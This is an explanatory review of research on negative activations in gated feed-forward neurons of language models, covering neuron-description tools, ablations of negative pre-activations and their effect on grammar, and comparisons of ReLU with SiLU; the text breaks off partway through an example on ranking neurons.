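Suppose a gated neuron's activations run from −20 to 6. The twenty texts with the highest activations show when the neuron adds up to 6 times its write vector, but not when it subtracts up to 20 times that vector. Reversing the signs of both the activations and the write vector gives an equivalent neuron, whose top twenty texts would be those with the most negative activations in the original.

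The obvious remedy is to also keep the texts that produce the neuron's most negative activations. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, did this for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a gated model. For each neuron, they collected the most positive and most negative examples separately and produced a description of each set, or about 917,000 descriptions in total.

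One of their neurons shows why this is useful. Its most negative activations come from texts about the Pacific Northwest: a trip to Portland, new homes in Kent, Washington, and salmon fishing in Puget Sound. Its most positive ones come from texts that mention the "eastern Sierra", east coast breweries and a timestamp ending in −0500, which is US Eastern time. Together, the two sets of texts suggest that the neuron distinguishes west from east and pushes the residual stream in opposite directions for the two, while the positive texts alone would suggest only a neuron for "eastern" things. The match with geography is loose, though, because the eastern Sierra is in California.

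For each end of the list, Choi and colleagues gave a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini 10 to 20 texts from that end, with the strongly activated tokens marked, and had it propose 25 descriptions. A smaller model then used each description to predict activations on new texts, 20 from the same extreme and five chosen at random. The researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations. The random texts penalise descriptions that are too broad.

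They compared the automated descriptions with a human expert's on 100 neurons, choosing one sign at random for each neuron. The automated descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61, and the expert's had 0.55. These averages and the scores reported for each layer combine the two signs, so they don't show whether negative activations are harder to describe than positive ones.

Using text examples from both extremes still leaves out the activations in between. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the neurons that matter most for a particular output sometimes have activations well short of their extremes, so a description of the extremes may not fit the text in question.

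### Splitting the examples four ways

Gated neurons present a second problem. Texts with an open gate produce the largest activations of either sign, so they tend to fill both ends of the list and crowd out texts with a negative gate value. Longer lists would not necessarily solve this.

GLUScope, a tool by Gerstner and Schütze, avoids this by keeping separate examples for each of the four sign combinations. They ran OLMo-7B-0424 on 45,734 texts of at most 1,024 tokens, drawn at random from Dolma, an open collection of training text. For each neuron and sign combination, they kept the 16 texts with the most extreme activations, and did the same for the gate value, the up value and the output of SiLU, which gives up to 256 examples per neuron. A text can appear only once in each list, so one long text with many peaks cannot fill it.

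The run took about five days on a single A100 GPU. The released data covers every neuron in the model, but the website has pages for only a selected few, since hundreds of thousands would be too many to read. Anyone can generate a page for another neuron in about a minute or less, without rerunning the model on all the text.

#### Neuron 31.9634

Gerstner and Schütze demonstrate the tool on neuron 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its write vector points close to the unembedding vectors of "again" and a few similar tokens, so a positive activation promotes "again". Its gate weights and up weights both point away from "again".

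The neuron's write vector suggests that it acts when "again" is a likely next token, but its reading weights suggest that it acts when "again" is unlikely. Its activations should also be mostly positive, since the gate and up weights point in similar directions.

The text examples contradict the prediction about the sign. By far the most common case is a positive gate value with a negative up value, so the neuron usually pushes "again" down:

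| Gate value | Up value | Effect on "again" | Share of tokens | Pattern in the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | lowers it | 67.7% | the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Negative | raises it slightly | 17.34% | "again" is the next token, or a plausible one |
| Positive | Positive | raises it | about 15% together with the row below | none that they could find |
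| Negative | Positive | lowers it slightly | see the row above | none that they could find |

The most positive activation, 3.48, came from combining two positive values. The strongest example of this combination was the word "door" followed by "often", and the next was the end of "volcanoes" followed by "body". These examples have no obvious connection to each other or to "again".

The most negative activation was −5.12, so the neuron's largest effect is a subtraction. The adverbs in these examples form a recognisable group, though Gerstner and Schütze see no obvious link to "again". One possible link is that "again" is also an adverb and could fill the same place in the sentence, so lowering its score would make the model more likely to predict the right adverb. Testing this would require removing the neuron and checking whether the model then predicts "again" more often in these places.

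The clear pattern appears only when both values are negative. Many of the strongest of these examples end in "once", where "again" is the obvious continuation. The residual stream in these cases already contains "again", and both sets of reading weights point away from it, so both dot products are negative. The activation is therefore positive, and the neuron adds more of "again" to the stream.

These activations never exceeded 1.58. With a negative gate value, even an activation of that size requires an up value of −5.7 or lower. The neuron's up weights respond very strongly to these texts, but the nearly closed gate lets only a small part of the response through.

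A researcher who counts a neuron as active only when its activation is positive would call this one inactive on more than two thirds of tokens, including those where it has its largest effect. Sorting by absolute value would bring the −5.12 to the top but would still miss "once again", because the activations there are too small to come first in either order. They appear only in a separate list of examples where both values are negative.

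It is unknown how often other neurons behave like this. Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron to show what their tool can do, and they already knew from its weights to look for "again". The clear pattern comes from just 16 texts, whereas both values were negative on about 3.5 million of the 20 million tokens. On most of those tokens, the activation must have been smaller than in the examples and may have had nothing to do with "again". The examples alone cannot show whether adding 1.58 times the write vector is enough to change the model's prediction.

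The four-way split has the advantage of not depending on the sign convention. Reversing the signs of the up weights and the write vector changes each group's label but not the texts in it. For example, the texts with two negative values all move to the list for a negative gate value and a positive up value.

### Reading the two signs from the weights

The text examples found for a neuron depend on the collection of text and on how many examples a researcher keeps. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for a neuron's functions in its weights instead. Multiplying one of its weight vectors by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Most neurons mix several functions, so no small group of related tokens has scores far from the rest, as it would if the neuron had a single clear function.

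Their method, ROTATE, tries to separate this mixture. It relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie very far from the others. Starting from a weight vector $w$, ROTATE searches for a nearby vector $v$ whose token scores $z$ have high kurtosis, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\,\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

The first term rewards a small group of outlying tokens. The rest penalises moving away from the original direction, and $\lambda$ balances the two. After finding each vector, the method masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in total. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors "vocabulary channels".

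To test whether the channels match what neurons do, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each channel, then write 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting sentences produced significantly higher activations. In four layers from Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 46% to 71% of channels passed. For the best rival method, which used features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break a model's internal state into simpler parts), the pass rate was 34% to 49%. They ran this test on gate weights, partly because the gate's output is mostly positive and so easier to analyse. The results are evidence that the channels are meaningful, but they don't show that the channels predict the sign of the final activation.

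They do treat the signs separately when describing whole neurons. They sort the channels of the up weights by whether the outlying tokens have positive or negative scores, and combine each group with all the gate channels. A language model then writes one description for positive activations and another for negative ones.

#### A neuron with two functions

For example, the positive activations of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, with a highest value of 2.76, come from technical text about signs and negation, such as code that compares two numbers or a passage explaining that x − y equals x + (−y). Its negative activations come from text about delay, such as the phrase "it wasn't until 1817", where the activation is −4.53.

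The gate weights have one channel for "negative" and another for "until", so the gate opens for either kind of text. The activation then takes the sign of the up value, which is 1.76 on the code and −2.25 on the phrase about 1817. When the activation is positive, the neuron promotes words like "negative" and "positive", closing brackets and dashes. When it is negative, the neuron promotes "wasn't" and "didn't", words for "until" in several languages, and "wait".

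This neuron's largest activation by magnitude is negative and easy to interpret, unlike that of neuron 31.9634. Someone who read only the texts with the most positive activations would have taken it for a neuron for mathematical signs and missed its role in sentences about time. Both neurons are hand-picked examples.

#### How well the descriptions work

Avrahamy and colleagues compared their descriptions with those from other methods on 150 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave a language model two descriptions of a neuron and a text that activated it, and the model chose the description that better explained the activation. The model compared each pair twice, once in each order, and a description won only if the model chose it both times.

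ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons against the descriptions by Choi and colleagues on texts ranked between 100th and 500th for activation. It performed almost the same on the top 100 texts as a simpler method that used the top 20 texts and a list of tokens from the neuron's weights, but did better on lower-ranked texts. Descriptions based on extreme texts thus seem to work well for extreme activations and less well for more moderate ones.

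These results again combine both signs. Separate figures come from a pilot on 20 neurons, in which Avrahamy and colleagues chose between versions of each method:

| Method | Version | Win rate, positive activations | Win rate, negative activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | up channels split by sign (chosen) | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| ROTATE | all up channels together | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| Top texts | with tokens from the weights (chosen) | 67.5% | 47.1% |
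| Top texts | without tokens from the weights | 57.5% | 61.8% |

Splitting the channels helped for both signs. The figures of 78.3% and 57.5% measure how often one version beat other versions of the same method, not how good its descriptions were. The comparison for positive activations also included one more competitor than the one for negative activations. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that negative activations are harder to describe.

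On negative activations, the rival method did better with texts alone than with added tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues nevertheless used the version with added tokens for both signs in the main comparison, reasoning that it had more information. On the negative side, ROTATE may therefore have been compared with the weaker version, although 20 neurons are too few to be sure.

Another problem is that ROTATE takes the sign of the activation from the up value, which is correct only when the gate value is positive. The up weights of neuron 31.9634 point away from "again", so ROTATE would put a channel for "again" in the description of negative activations. But on the "once again" texts the gate and up values are both negative, so the activation is positive and the channel belongs in the description of positive activations.

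### Linking concepts to ranges of activation

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to moderate activations. It argues that a neuron can respond to several concepts and that each concept tends to produce activations within its own range. For instance, activations on business news might cluster around one value, and activations on technology news around another. One could then interfere with a single concept by changing the neuron's value only when it falls in that concept's range.

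They use "neuron" to mean one entry of the vector that a transformer layer outputs, not a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. An entry of this kind has no gate or write vector, and it is less likely to be meaningful on its own, for the reason Elhage and colleagues give. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about feed-forward neurons.

For each concept, Haider and colleagues take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's values on texts about that concept, and define the range as

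$$[\mu - 2.5\,\sigma,\;\; \mu + 2.5\,\sigma]$$

If the values follow a normal distribution, the range covers almost 99% of them. To remove a concept, they set a neuron to zero only when its value fell inside the range. They compared this with setting the same neurons to zero on every text, using half of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 and 30% of those in Llama-3.2-3B. The models classified news stories (AG-News), short texts about emotions (Emotions) and encyclopaedia entries (DBPedia-14).

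| Model and task | Target concept: accuracy lost with full masking | Target concept: accuracy lost with range masking | Other concepts: accuracy lost with full masking | Other concepts: accuracy lost with range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
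| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Range masking removed the target concept about as well as full masking and did less damage to other concepts. It also did less harm to Llama's general abilities. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.0 before masking, 11.6 to 12.8 with full masking, and around 8 with range masking.

Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because range masking changes only some of the values that full masking changes. Range masking still impairs the target concept just as much, which is more informative. But Llama lost between 48 and 66 points of accuracy on concepts the procedure was supposed to leave alone, so the ranges are far from separating concepts cleanly.

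The reason seems to be that the concepts overlap. Haider and colleagues describe this overlap as limited, but in Llama about three quarters of the overlaps between pairs of emotions were above 50%, and only 4% were below 25%. The concepts were better separated in BERT, an older model that they had fine-tuned for the tasks, where 86% of the overlaps between encyclopaedia categories were below 25%.

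#### Negative values in a range

Haider and colleagues include negative values in their method. They choose which neurons to mask by average absolute activation, but the range for each concept keeps its sign. If a neuron's activations for a concept have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the range is −5 to −3, and the method treats it the same way as a range from 3 to 5.

They don't analyse negative values separately, however, and a range can include both signs. For example, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the range is −2 to 3. If the same rule were applied to a gated neuron, a text on which the neuron subtracts twice its write vector and a text on which it adds three times that vector would count as examples of the same concept.

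Narrower ranges would solve that problem but would still not separate all four sign combinations. In neuron 31.9634, the "once again" texts produce activations of up to 1.58, while texts with an open gate produce positive activations of up to 3.48. An activation of 1.5 could therefore belong to either group. Telling them apart would require separate ranges for the gate value and the up value.

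## Negative values before the activation function and their part in syntax

When the gate value of a SwiGLU neuron is negative, SiLU limits the neuron's activation to 0.28 times the up value in magnitude, and researchers have mostly ignored these activations. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether trained models depend on them. They set the negative pre-activations of 1% of neurons to zero. This lowered the accuracy of two of their three main models from about 84% to 55% on a grammar test where guessing gives 50%.

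In a gated model, the pre-activation is the gate value, so this experiment removes small activations of either sign. It does not affect large negative activations, which occur only when the gate is open.

### Wasserstein neurons

Kong and colleagues chose neurons by the distribution of their pre-activations and not by what they respond to. They ran WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through a model and recorded each neuron's pre-activation at every token. They rescaled the values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computed the Wasserstein distance between the result and a standard normal distribution. This distance measures how far one would have to move the values of one distribution, on average, to turn it into the other. Its most common form for single numbers is

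$$W = \int_0^1 \left|F^{-1}(u) - \Phi^{-1}(u)\right|\,du$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the value that a share $u$ of the neuron's pre-activations fall below, and $\Phi^{-1}(u)$ is the same for the normal distribution. A perfectly Gaussian neuron has a distance of 0. If half of a neuron's rescaled values were −1 and the other half 1, the distance would be about 0.54.

The neurons with the largest distances are called Wasserstein neurons. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues had described them in an earlier paper, which found that models suffer unusually badly when researchers remove them. They also tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. A second measure, mapping difficulty, captures this property directly. For random pairs of input vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ with pre-activations $y_i$ and $y_j$, it is the average of

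$$\frac{|y_i-y_j|\,/\,\text{median difference in } y}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\,/\,\text{maximum difference in } x}$$

If two inputs are a fifth as far apart as the most distant pair, but their pre-activations differ by three times the median, the pair contributes 3/0.2, or 15. A high average means that the neuron separates inputs that are close together.

The two measures mostly pick out the same neurons. Kong and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons by each measure in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the layer, 67% to 83% of the neurons on at least one list were on both. The Wasserstein list overlapped much less with lists of the neurons with the most lopsided distributions (53% at most), and less still with lists of those with the heaviest tails (28% at most). The main experiment gave similar results when they selected neurons by mapping difficulty.

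The rescaling removes the mean, so a high Wasserstein distance could come from irregularities above or below zero. Plots of individual neurons suggested that negative values matter. In OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, typical Wasserstein neurons have a roughly Gaussian peak below zero and some irregularity in the positive tail. In Pythia 1.4B, an ungated GELU model, the main peak is near zero, with several smaller peaks below it. This difference makes sense because ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so grouping those values has no benefit.

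### Telling two negative values apart

Kong and colleagues propose that these neurons perform "negative differentiation". The neuron gives two similar inputs negative pre-activations of different sizes, and the activation function preserves part of the difference. For example, SiLU turns pre-activations of −0.8 and −4 into about −0.25 and −0.07. In a gated neuron with an up value of 5, the activations would be about −1.24 and −0.36. Setting both pre-activations to zero makes both activations zero and removes the difference.

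Values that differ widely before the activation function can be nearly equal after it. SiLU rises on both sides of its lowest point, so pre-activations of −0.8 and −1.9 both give about −0.25. GELU maps both −4 and −8 to nearly zero. Wasserstein distance and mapping difficulty both use pre-activation values, so they do not measure how much of the separation reaches the rest of the model.

Neuron 5176, one of the paper's examples, separates words with mainly grammatical functions. Kong and colleagues examined the ten token pairs it separated most strongly relative to the distance between the two tokens' input vectors. In eight of these pairs, both pre-activations were negative but clearly different.

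They found other recognisable patterns in the second feed-forward layer of Pythia 1.4B:

| Neuron | What it separates |
|---|---|
| 1168 | "and" from a variety of other tokens |
| 4093 | past-tense verbs from other tokens |
| 4457 | prepositions and similar words from determiners such as "the" |
| 4606 | punctuation from other tokens |
| 5776 | numbers from other tokens |
| 6984 | determiners from other tokens |

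The relevant parts of speech were much more common among each neuron's 50 most separated pairs than in WikiText-2 as a whole. But these are selected examples and do not show what share of Wasserstein neurons have such a clear grammatical role.

To find out how common negative differentiation is, Kong and colleagues examined the 5% of neurons with the highest mapping difficulty in each layer of Pythia 1.4B. For each neuron, they kept the 100 most strongly separated of 1,000 pairs and recorded the signs of the two values in each pair. Pairs with two negative values made up at least 30% in every layer except the first, and were most common in the second layer. Pairs with two positive values were comparatively rare.

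Llama 3.1 8B showed less negative differentiation. Among the top 0.5% of its neurons, most of the strongly separated pairs had one positive and one negative value. Pairs with two negative values were more common in early layers than in later ones, but still a minority. The paper's clearest evidence of negative differentiation therefore comes from a small ungated model, while its main evidence about grammar comes from larger gated models.

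### The main ablation

To test whether models use the negative values, Kong and colleagues replaced each pre-activation $a$ of the chosen neurons with

$$a' = \max(a, 0)$$

and changed nothing else. In most tests, they did this to the 1% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in every layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so this affected about 143 of them. The other two models were Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base, which also use SwiGLU.

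Perplexity rose steeply as more neurons were affected, doubling at 2% of neurons in Llama and Mistral and at 5% in Qwen. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

A model that predicts text worse in general might also make more grammatical mistakes, so the comparison needs a control with equal overall damage. Kong and colleagues set negative pre-activations to zero in more and more neurons, starting with those that had the lowest Wasserstein distances, until perplexity had risen by the same amount. This took about half of all neurons in Mistral, 35% to 40% in Llama and 20% in Qwen. A second control used a random 1% of neurons, drawn ten times.

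The grammar tests use pairs of sentences that differ only slightly, such as "The pilots near the tower wave" and "The pilots near the tower waves". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering a wide range of grammatical phenomena. Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE) has about 350,000 pairs covering three: agreement between subject and verb, reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context.

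| Model | Test | Original | Top 1% by Wasserstein distance | Control with equal perplexity | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

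On TSE, Llama and Mistral lost most of their ability to choose the grammatical sentence after the ablation, while the control, which changed at least forty times as many neurons, slightly improved their scores. Their losses on BLiMP were much smaller. Both tests include subject-verb agreement, so the ablation must affect some kinds of sentences far more than others.

In Llama, Kong and colleagues also compared how much each intervention lowered the probability of individual tokens in ordinary text. The Wasserstein ablation lowered it more than the control did for determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, but not for nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. This fits the grammar results and does not rely on specially written sentence pairs.

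#### Tests of other abilities

If the neurons specialise in grammar, the ablation should do less harm elsewhere. Kong and colleagues ran eight multiple-choice benchmarks of science knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. The averages below come from their published scores:

| Model | Original | Top 1% by Wasserstein distance | Control with equal perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
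| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

In Llama and Mistral, the Wasserstein ablation did more harm than the control on grammar tests, while the control did more harm on seven of the eight other benchmarks, all except TruthfulQA. This pattern, which psychologists call a double dissociation, is better evidence of specialisation than a loss on one kind of test alone. If the grammar tests were merely easier to disrupt, the control should have disrupted them too.

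The pattern is clearest in Mistral, which lost 30 points on TSE but only one on the other benchmarks. Llama lost 7.2 points on the reading test BoolQ and 4.8 on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. It lost an average of 3.9 points across the eight benchmarks, about the same as on BLiMP. The evidence that grammar is especially vulnerable in Llama therefore depends heavily on TSE.

Qwen does not show a double dissociation. Scores on four of the eight benchmarks fell more under the Wasserstein ablation than under the control, and the two averages are almost equal. The control also reduced both grammar scores. The remaining evidence for a dissociation is the larger loss on TSE under the Wasserstein ablation, 6.2 points compared with 2.4 for the control. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between models, but they also report averages over all three, which hide how Qwen differs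 from the other two.

#### What the controls leave open

The control with equal perplexity uses neurons from the opposite end of the Wasserstein ranking, and these neurons may also be unusual. A larger set of random neurons that raised perplexity by the same amount would show how typical neurons compare. The random 1% cannot show this because it barely changed perplexity.

The controls also don't match how much output the ablation removes from each neuron. With the same up value, it removes about eight times as much from a neuron whose gate value is often near −1.3 as from one whose gate value is often near −5. The ablation can do as much damage when applied to 1% of neurons as to 40%, perhaps partly because the negative gate values of the 1% let more output through. This would not explain why the damage falls on grammar.

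### Layers and training

Kong and colleagues divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and repeated the ablation in each group. The effects were strongest in the early layers, and small losses in separate groups added up through the model.

They also changed one layer at a time and compared the drop in grammatical accuracy with the layer's share of strongly separated pairs in which both values were negative. Changing layers with a larger share of these pairs reduced accuracy more on both BLiMP and TSE, and both the share and the drop peaked in the earliest layers. The shares of other kinds of pairs were weakly or inversely related to the drop.

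Kong and colleagues concede that this correlation could arise even if pairs of negative pre-activations had no special importance for grammar. Setting negative values to zero erases the whole difference between two negative pre-activations but only part of the difference between a negative and a positive one. With SiLU, for example, pre-activations of 2 and −1 give 1.76 and −0.27 before the ablation and 1.76 and 0 after it, which are still far apart. Layers with more negative pairs would therefore lose more separation in any case. Kong and colleagues treat the correlation as suggestive and rely on the ablation scores for their main claim.

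Pythia is a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and its developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Kong and colleagues identified the top 1% of neurons in the second feed-forward layer at the end of training and traced them back through the checkpoints. These neurons' Wasserstein distances rose sharply within the first 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens. Their weights changed faster than average early on and then settled. Larger models generally had neurons with larger Wasserstein distances.

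TSE accuracy rose along with these distances, but many things improve together early in training, so this correlation is weak evidence of a causal link. Kong and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation at successive checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, using the same 5% of neurons each time. The ablation harmed grammar more as the neurons' distributions became less Gaussian, whereas the harm from the two controls had little or no relationship with this change. The model seems to depend more on the negative values of these neurons as their unusual distributions develop.

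### Sign and size

Kong and colleagues tried three other changes to the activation function of the same neurons. One replaced SiLU with ReLU for positive values only, so that a pre-activation of 2 gave 2 instead of 1.76. This had very little effect, so the exact shape of SiLU above zero doesn't matter much.

Another experiment set the positive values to zero and kept the negative ones. This did more damage than removing the negative values, and much more than making the same change to random neurons, so the positive pre-activations matter more overall, even in Wasserstein neurons. The experiment in a gated model removed the large activations of both signs together, so its results don't separate the effects of the two signs.

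The last change reversed the sign of the output for negative pre-activations, so that a SiLU output of −0.25 became 0.25. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, more than setting the positive values to zero did. Because the reversal keeps the size of each output, Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign itself carries essential information.

However, the reversal does not isolate the effect of the sign, because it changes each output by twice as much as the main ablation does. For example, an output of −0.25 changes by 0.5 when it is reversed to 0.25, but by only 0.25 when it is set to 0. A larger change would normally do more damage even if the sign had no special importance.

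As a rough estimate, suppose that setting the negative values of the top 2% to zero would double perplexity here, as it did in Llama and Mistral, and that the loss rises with the square of the change. A change twice as large would then multiply perplexity by 16, to about 104. The actual perplexity is 2,277, more than twenty times higher, so under this rule doubling the change does not explain the result. But the rule holds only for small changes, and this model has moved far beyond that. Errors in early layers also feed into every later layer.

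A fairer test would compare reversing the sign of each negative output with tripling the output. Both change −0.25 by 0.5, but tripling keeps the sign. If tripling did much less damage, the sign would explain the damage from reversal better than the size of the change would.

### Replacing SiLU and GELU with ReLU

Some researchers have removed the negative region from entire models to reduce the computation they need. When ReLU outputs zero, the computer can skip the multiplications with that neuron's write vector. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) replaced SiLU with ReLU in Llama 7B and GELU with ReLU in Falcon 7B, then trained both models further on 30 billion tokens, about 3% of Llama's original training.

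Accuracy dropped at the replacement but recovered most of the loss quickly. The averages over nine benchmarks were:

| Model | Original | With ReLU, after further training | Share of neurons at zero with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 68.4 | 67.1 | 62% |
| Falcon 7B | 66.8 | 65.2 | 94% |

The distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during the extra training, so the models do not seem to have recovered by moving many values from below zero to above it. But a change in 1% of neurons could easily go unnoticed in a distribution over whole layers, so Wasserstein neurons may have behaved differently.

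Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried Llama with a "shifted ReLU", which outputs zero for every gate value below 1. It initially did worse than ordinary ReLU but reached about the same accuracy after more training. So the model could also learn to do without some of its positive gate values.

Kong and colleagues suggest that losing negative values may explain why such models do not fully return to their original performance. This is possible, but Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the extra training may have caused part of the gap. None of their nine benchmarks tests grammar directly. Running TSE on a converted model before and after the extra training would be a simple way to test whether its grammar breaks and whether it recovers.

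#### Training with ReLU from the start

A model trained with ReLU never has negative outputs from its activation function, so it cannot have learned to depend on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained versions of OPT with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, using ReLU, GELU, SiLU and a function between SiLU and ReLU. All performed about equally well. They argue that any small advantage of SiLU or GELU would disappear if the ReLU model were trained slightly longer.

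Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, found a small but clear difference in gated models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They also tested the two sides of zero separately, by combining the negative half of one function with the positive half of the other. The table gives the loss on new text, which is the logarithm of perplexity:

| Output for negative gate values | Output for positive gate values | Loss, 1.5B model | Loss, 3B model |
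|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| SiLU | unchanged, as in ReLU | 2.124 | 1.980 |
| zero | SiLU | 2.151 | 2.033 |
| zero | unchanged, as in ReLU | 2.161 | 2.043 |

Perplexity was about 4% higher with ReLU than with SiLU in the smaller model and 7% higher in the larger one. Nearly all of this difference comes from negative inputs to the activation function.

The negative outputs could be useful to the finished model, or they could make training easier. ReLU is flat below zero, so a neuron's weights get no gradient from inputs that make its pre-activation negative. SiLU has a slope there, so training can continue to adjust the neuron.

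Another experiment by Lomeli and colleagues helps to separate the two. During training, they chose randomly between SiLU and ReLU each time a gate value was negative. They used only ReLU for the last 5% of steps, so the activation function in the finished models had no output below zero. When tested with ReLU, the smaller models had losses of 2.305 to 2.530 before the switch and 2.138 to 2.148 after it, lower than the 2.161 of the model trained with ReLU throughout. The larger models' losses fell from a range of 2.257 to 2.889 to about 2.00.

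At their best, these models closed 59% of the gap between ReLU and SiLU at the smaller size and 74% at the larger. They ended with the same activation function as an ordinary ReLU model, so the improvement must come from how they trained. More than half of the benefit of SiLU's negative side may therefore come from its effect on training rather than its use in the finished model. The rest could come from the negative outputs themselves, or from the short time the models had to adapt to ReLU.

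Training with SiLU alone and switching to ReLU at the end worked less well. The loss spiked at the switch and quickly fell again, but the result was no better than training with ReLU from the start. This fits the idea that a SiLU model comes to depend on its negative outputs unless they are randomly removed during training. The low learning rate may also have limited the recovery, since with 5% of training left it was about 1/60 of its peak.

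Results from other models are consistent with this. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) tested a gated layer with fewer trained weights and found that ReLU was slightly weaker than GELU or SiLU, though the ReLU version still had about the same average accuracy as a standard SwiGLU model. In *Training nGPT* (2026), SwiGLU's advantage over squared ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,z)^2$, grew with model size until the training losses differed by 1%. The two functions also differ above zero, so the negative side may account for only part of the advantage. The paper's main experiments still used squared ReLU, which followed the architecture of Nemotron-3 and ran up to 5% faster.

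### Why a model can depend on values that its architecture does not need

These results do not contradict Kong and colleagues' findings, because ablation measures how much a trained model relies on something, while training from scratch without it tests whether a model can learn to work without it.

Training adjusts all the weights together, so if a neuron outputs −0.25 on one word and −0.07 on a similar word, later layers can learn to use that difference. When a researcher sets both outputs to zero, the later layers keep the same weights but receive an input they were not trained on. Performance can drop severely as a result, even if another set of weights could have done the job equally well.

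A ReLU model can make the same distinction with positive values. Reversing the sign of a neuron's gate weights would change the gate values in the earlier example from −0.8 and −4 to 0.8 and 4, and ReLU would pass both on unchanged. They would differ by 3.2, much more than the 0.18 between SiLU's outputs for the original values.

The reversed neuron's gate closes on the inputs that used to open it, so if the original neuron also had useful positive responses, the model would need a second neuron to keep them. A SiLU neuron can combine strong responses above zero with weaker distinctions below it. This might account for some of SiLU's small advantage over ReLU, although none of these studies measured this effect.

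The same gap between dependence and necessity exists on the positive side. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, asked whether a gated layer needs SiLU's output to keep growing as the gate value rises. They compared SwiGLU with a layer called MemGLU, whose gate function is

$$c_0\,\tanh(g)\,\operatorname{sech}(g)$$

where $g$ is the gate value and $c_0$ is a constant that matches the typical size of SiLU's output. The function peaks at a gate value of about 0.88 and then returns to zero. Its negative half mirrors its positive half with the opposite sign, so negative gate values can have just as much effect as positive ones.

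The trained SwiGLU models depended heavily on large positive gate values. In a model with 30 million parameters, the 5% of gate values above 0.88 supplied 55% of the total squared activation. Removing the positive tail after training raised the loss by 0.96, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.6. In a model with 9 million parameters, the same change raised the loss by 0.40.

Averaged over three pairs of runs, MemGLU models trained from scratch had 0.11% lower loss than SwiGLU models at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher loss at 30 million. In the larger MemGLU model, 4% of gate values were still above 0.88, but they supplied only 9% of the total squared activation, so the model relied mostly on gate values outside that range.

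These models are hundreds of times smaller than the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that Kong and colleagues used in their main ablation. Ge and colleagues also did not test grammar. The damage from removing the tail more than doubled between the two sizes, while the difference between models trained from scratch stayed close to 0.1%.

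## How rankings of neurons treat negative activations

A large language model has hundreds of thousands of feed-forward neurons, too many to examine one by one. Researchers who want to explain an output therefore score each neuron and study those with the highest scores. A neuron with an activation of −5 can rank first or last, depending on how the score is defined.

### Four neurons in four orders

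Suppose that four neurons in the same layer have these values at one token:

| Neuron | Activation | Write length | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | −5 | 1 | −0.4 |
| C | 3 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| D | −0.2 | 2 | 3.5 |

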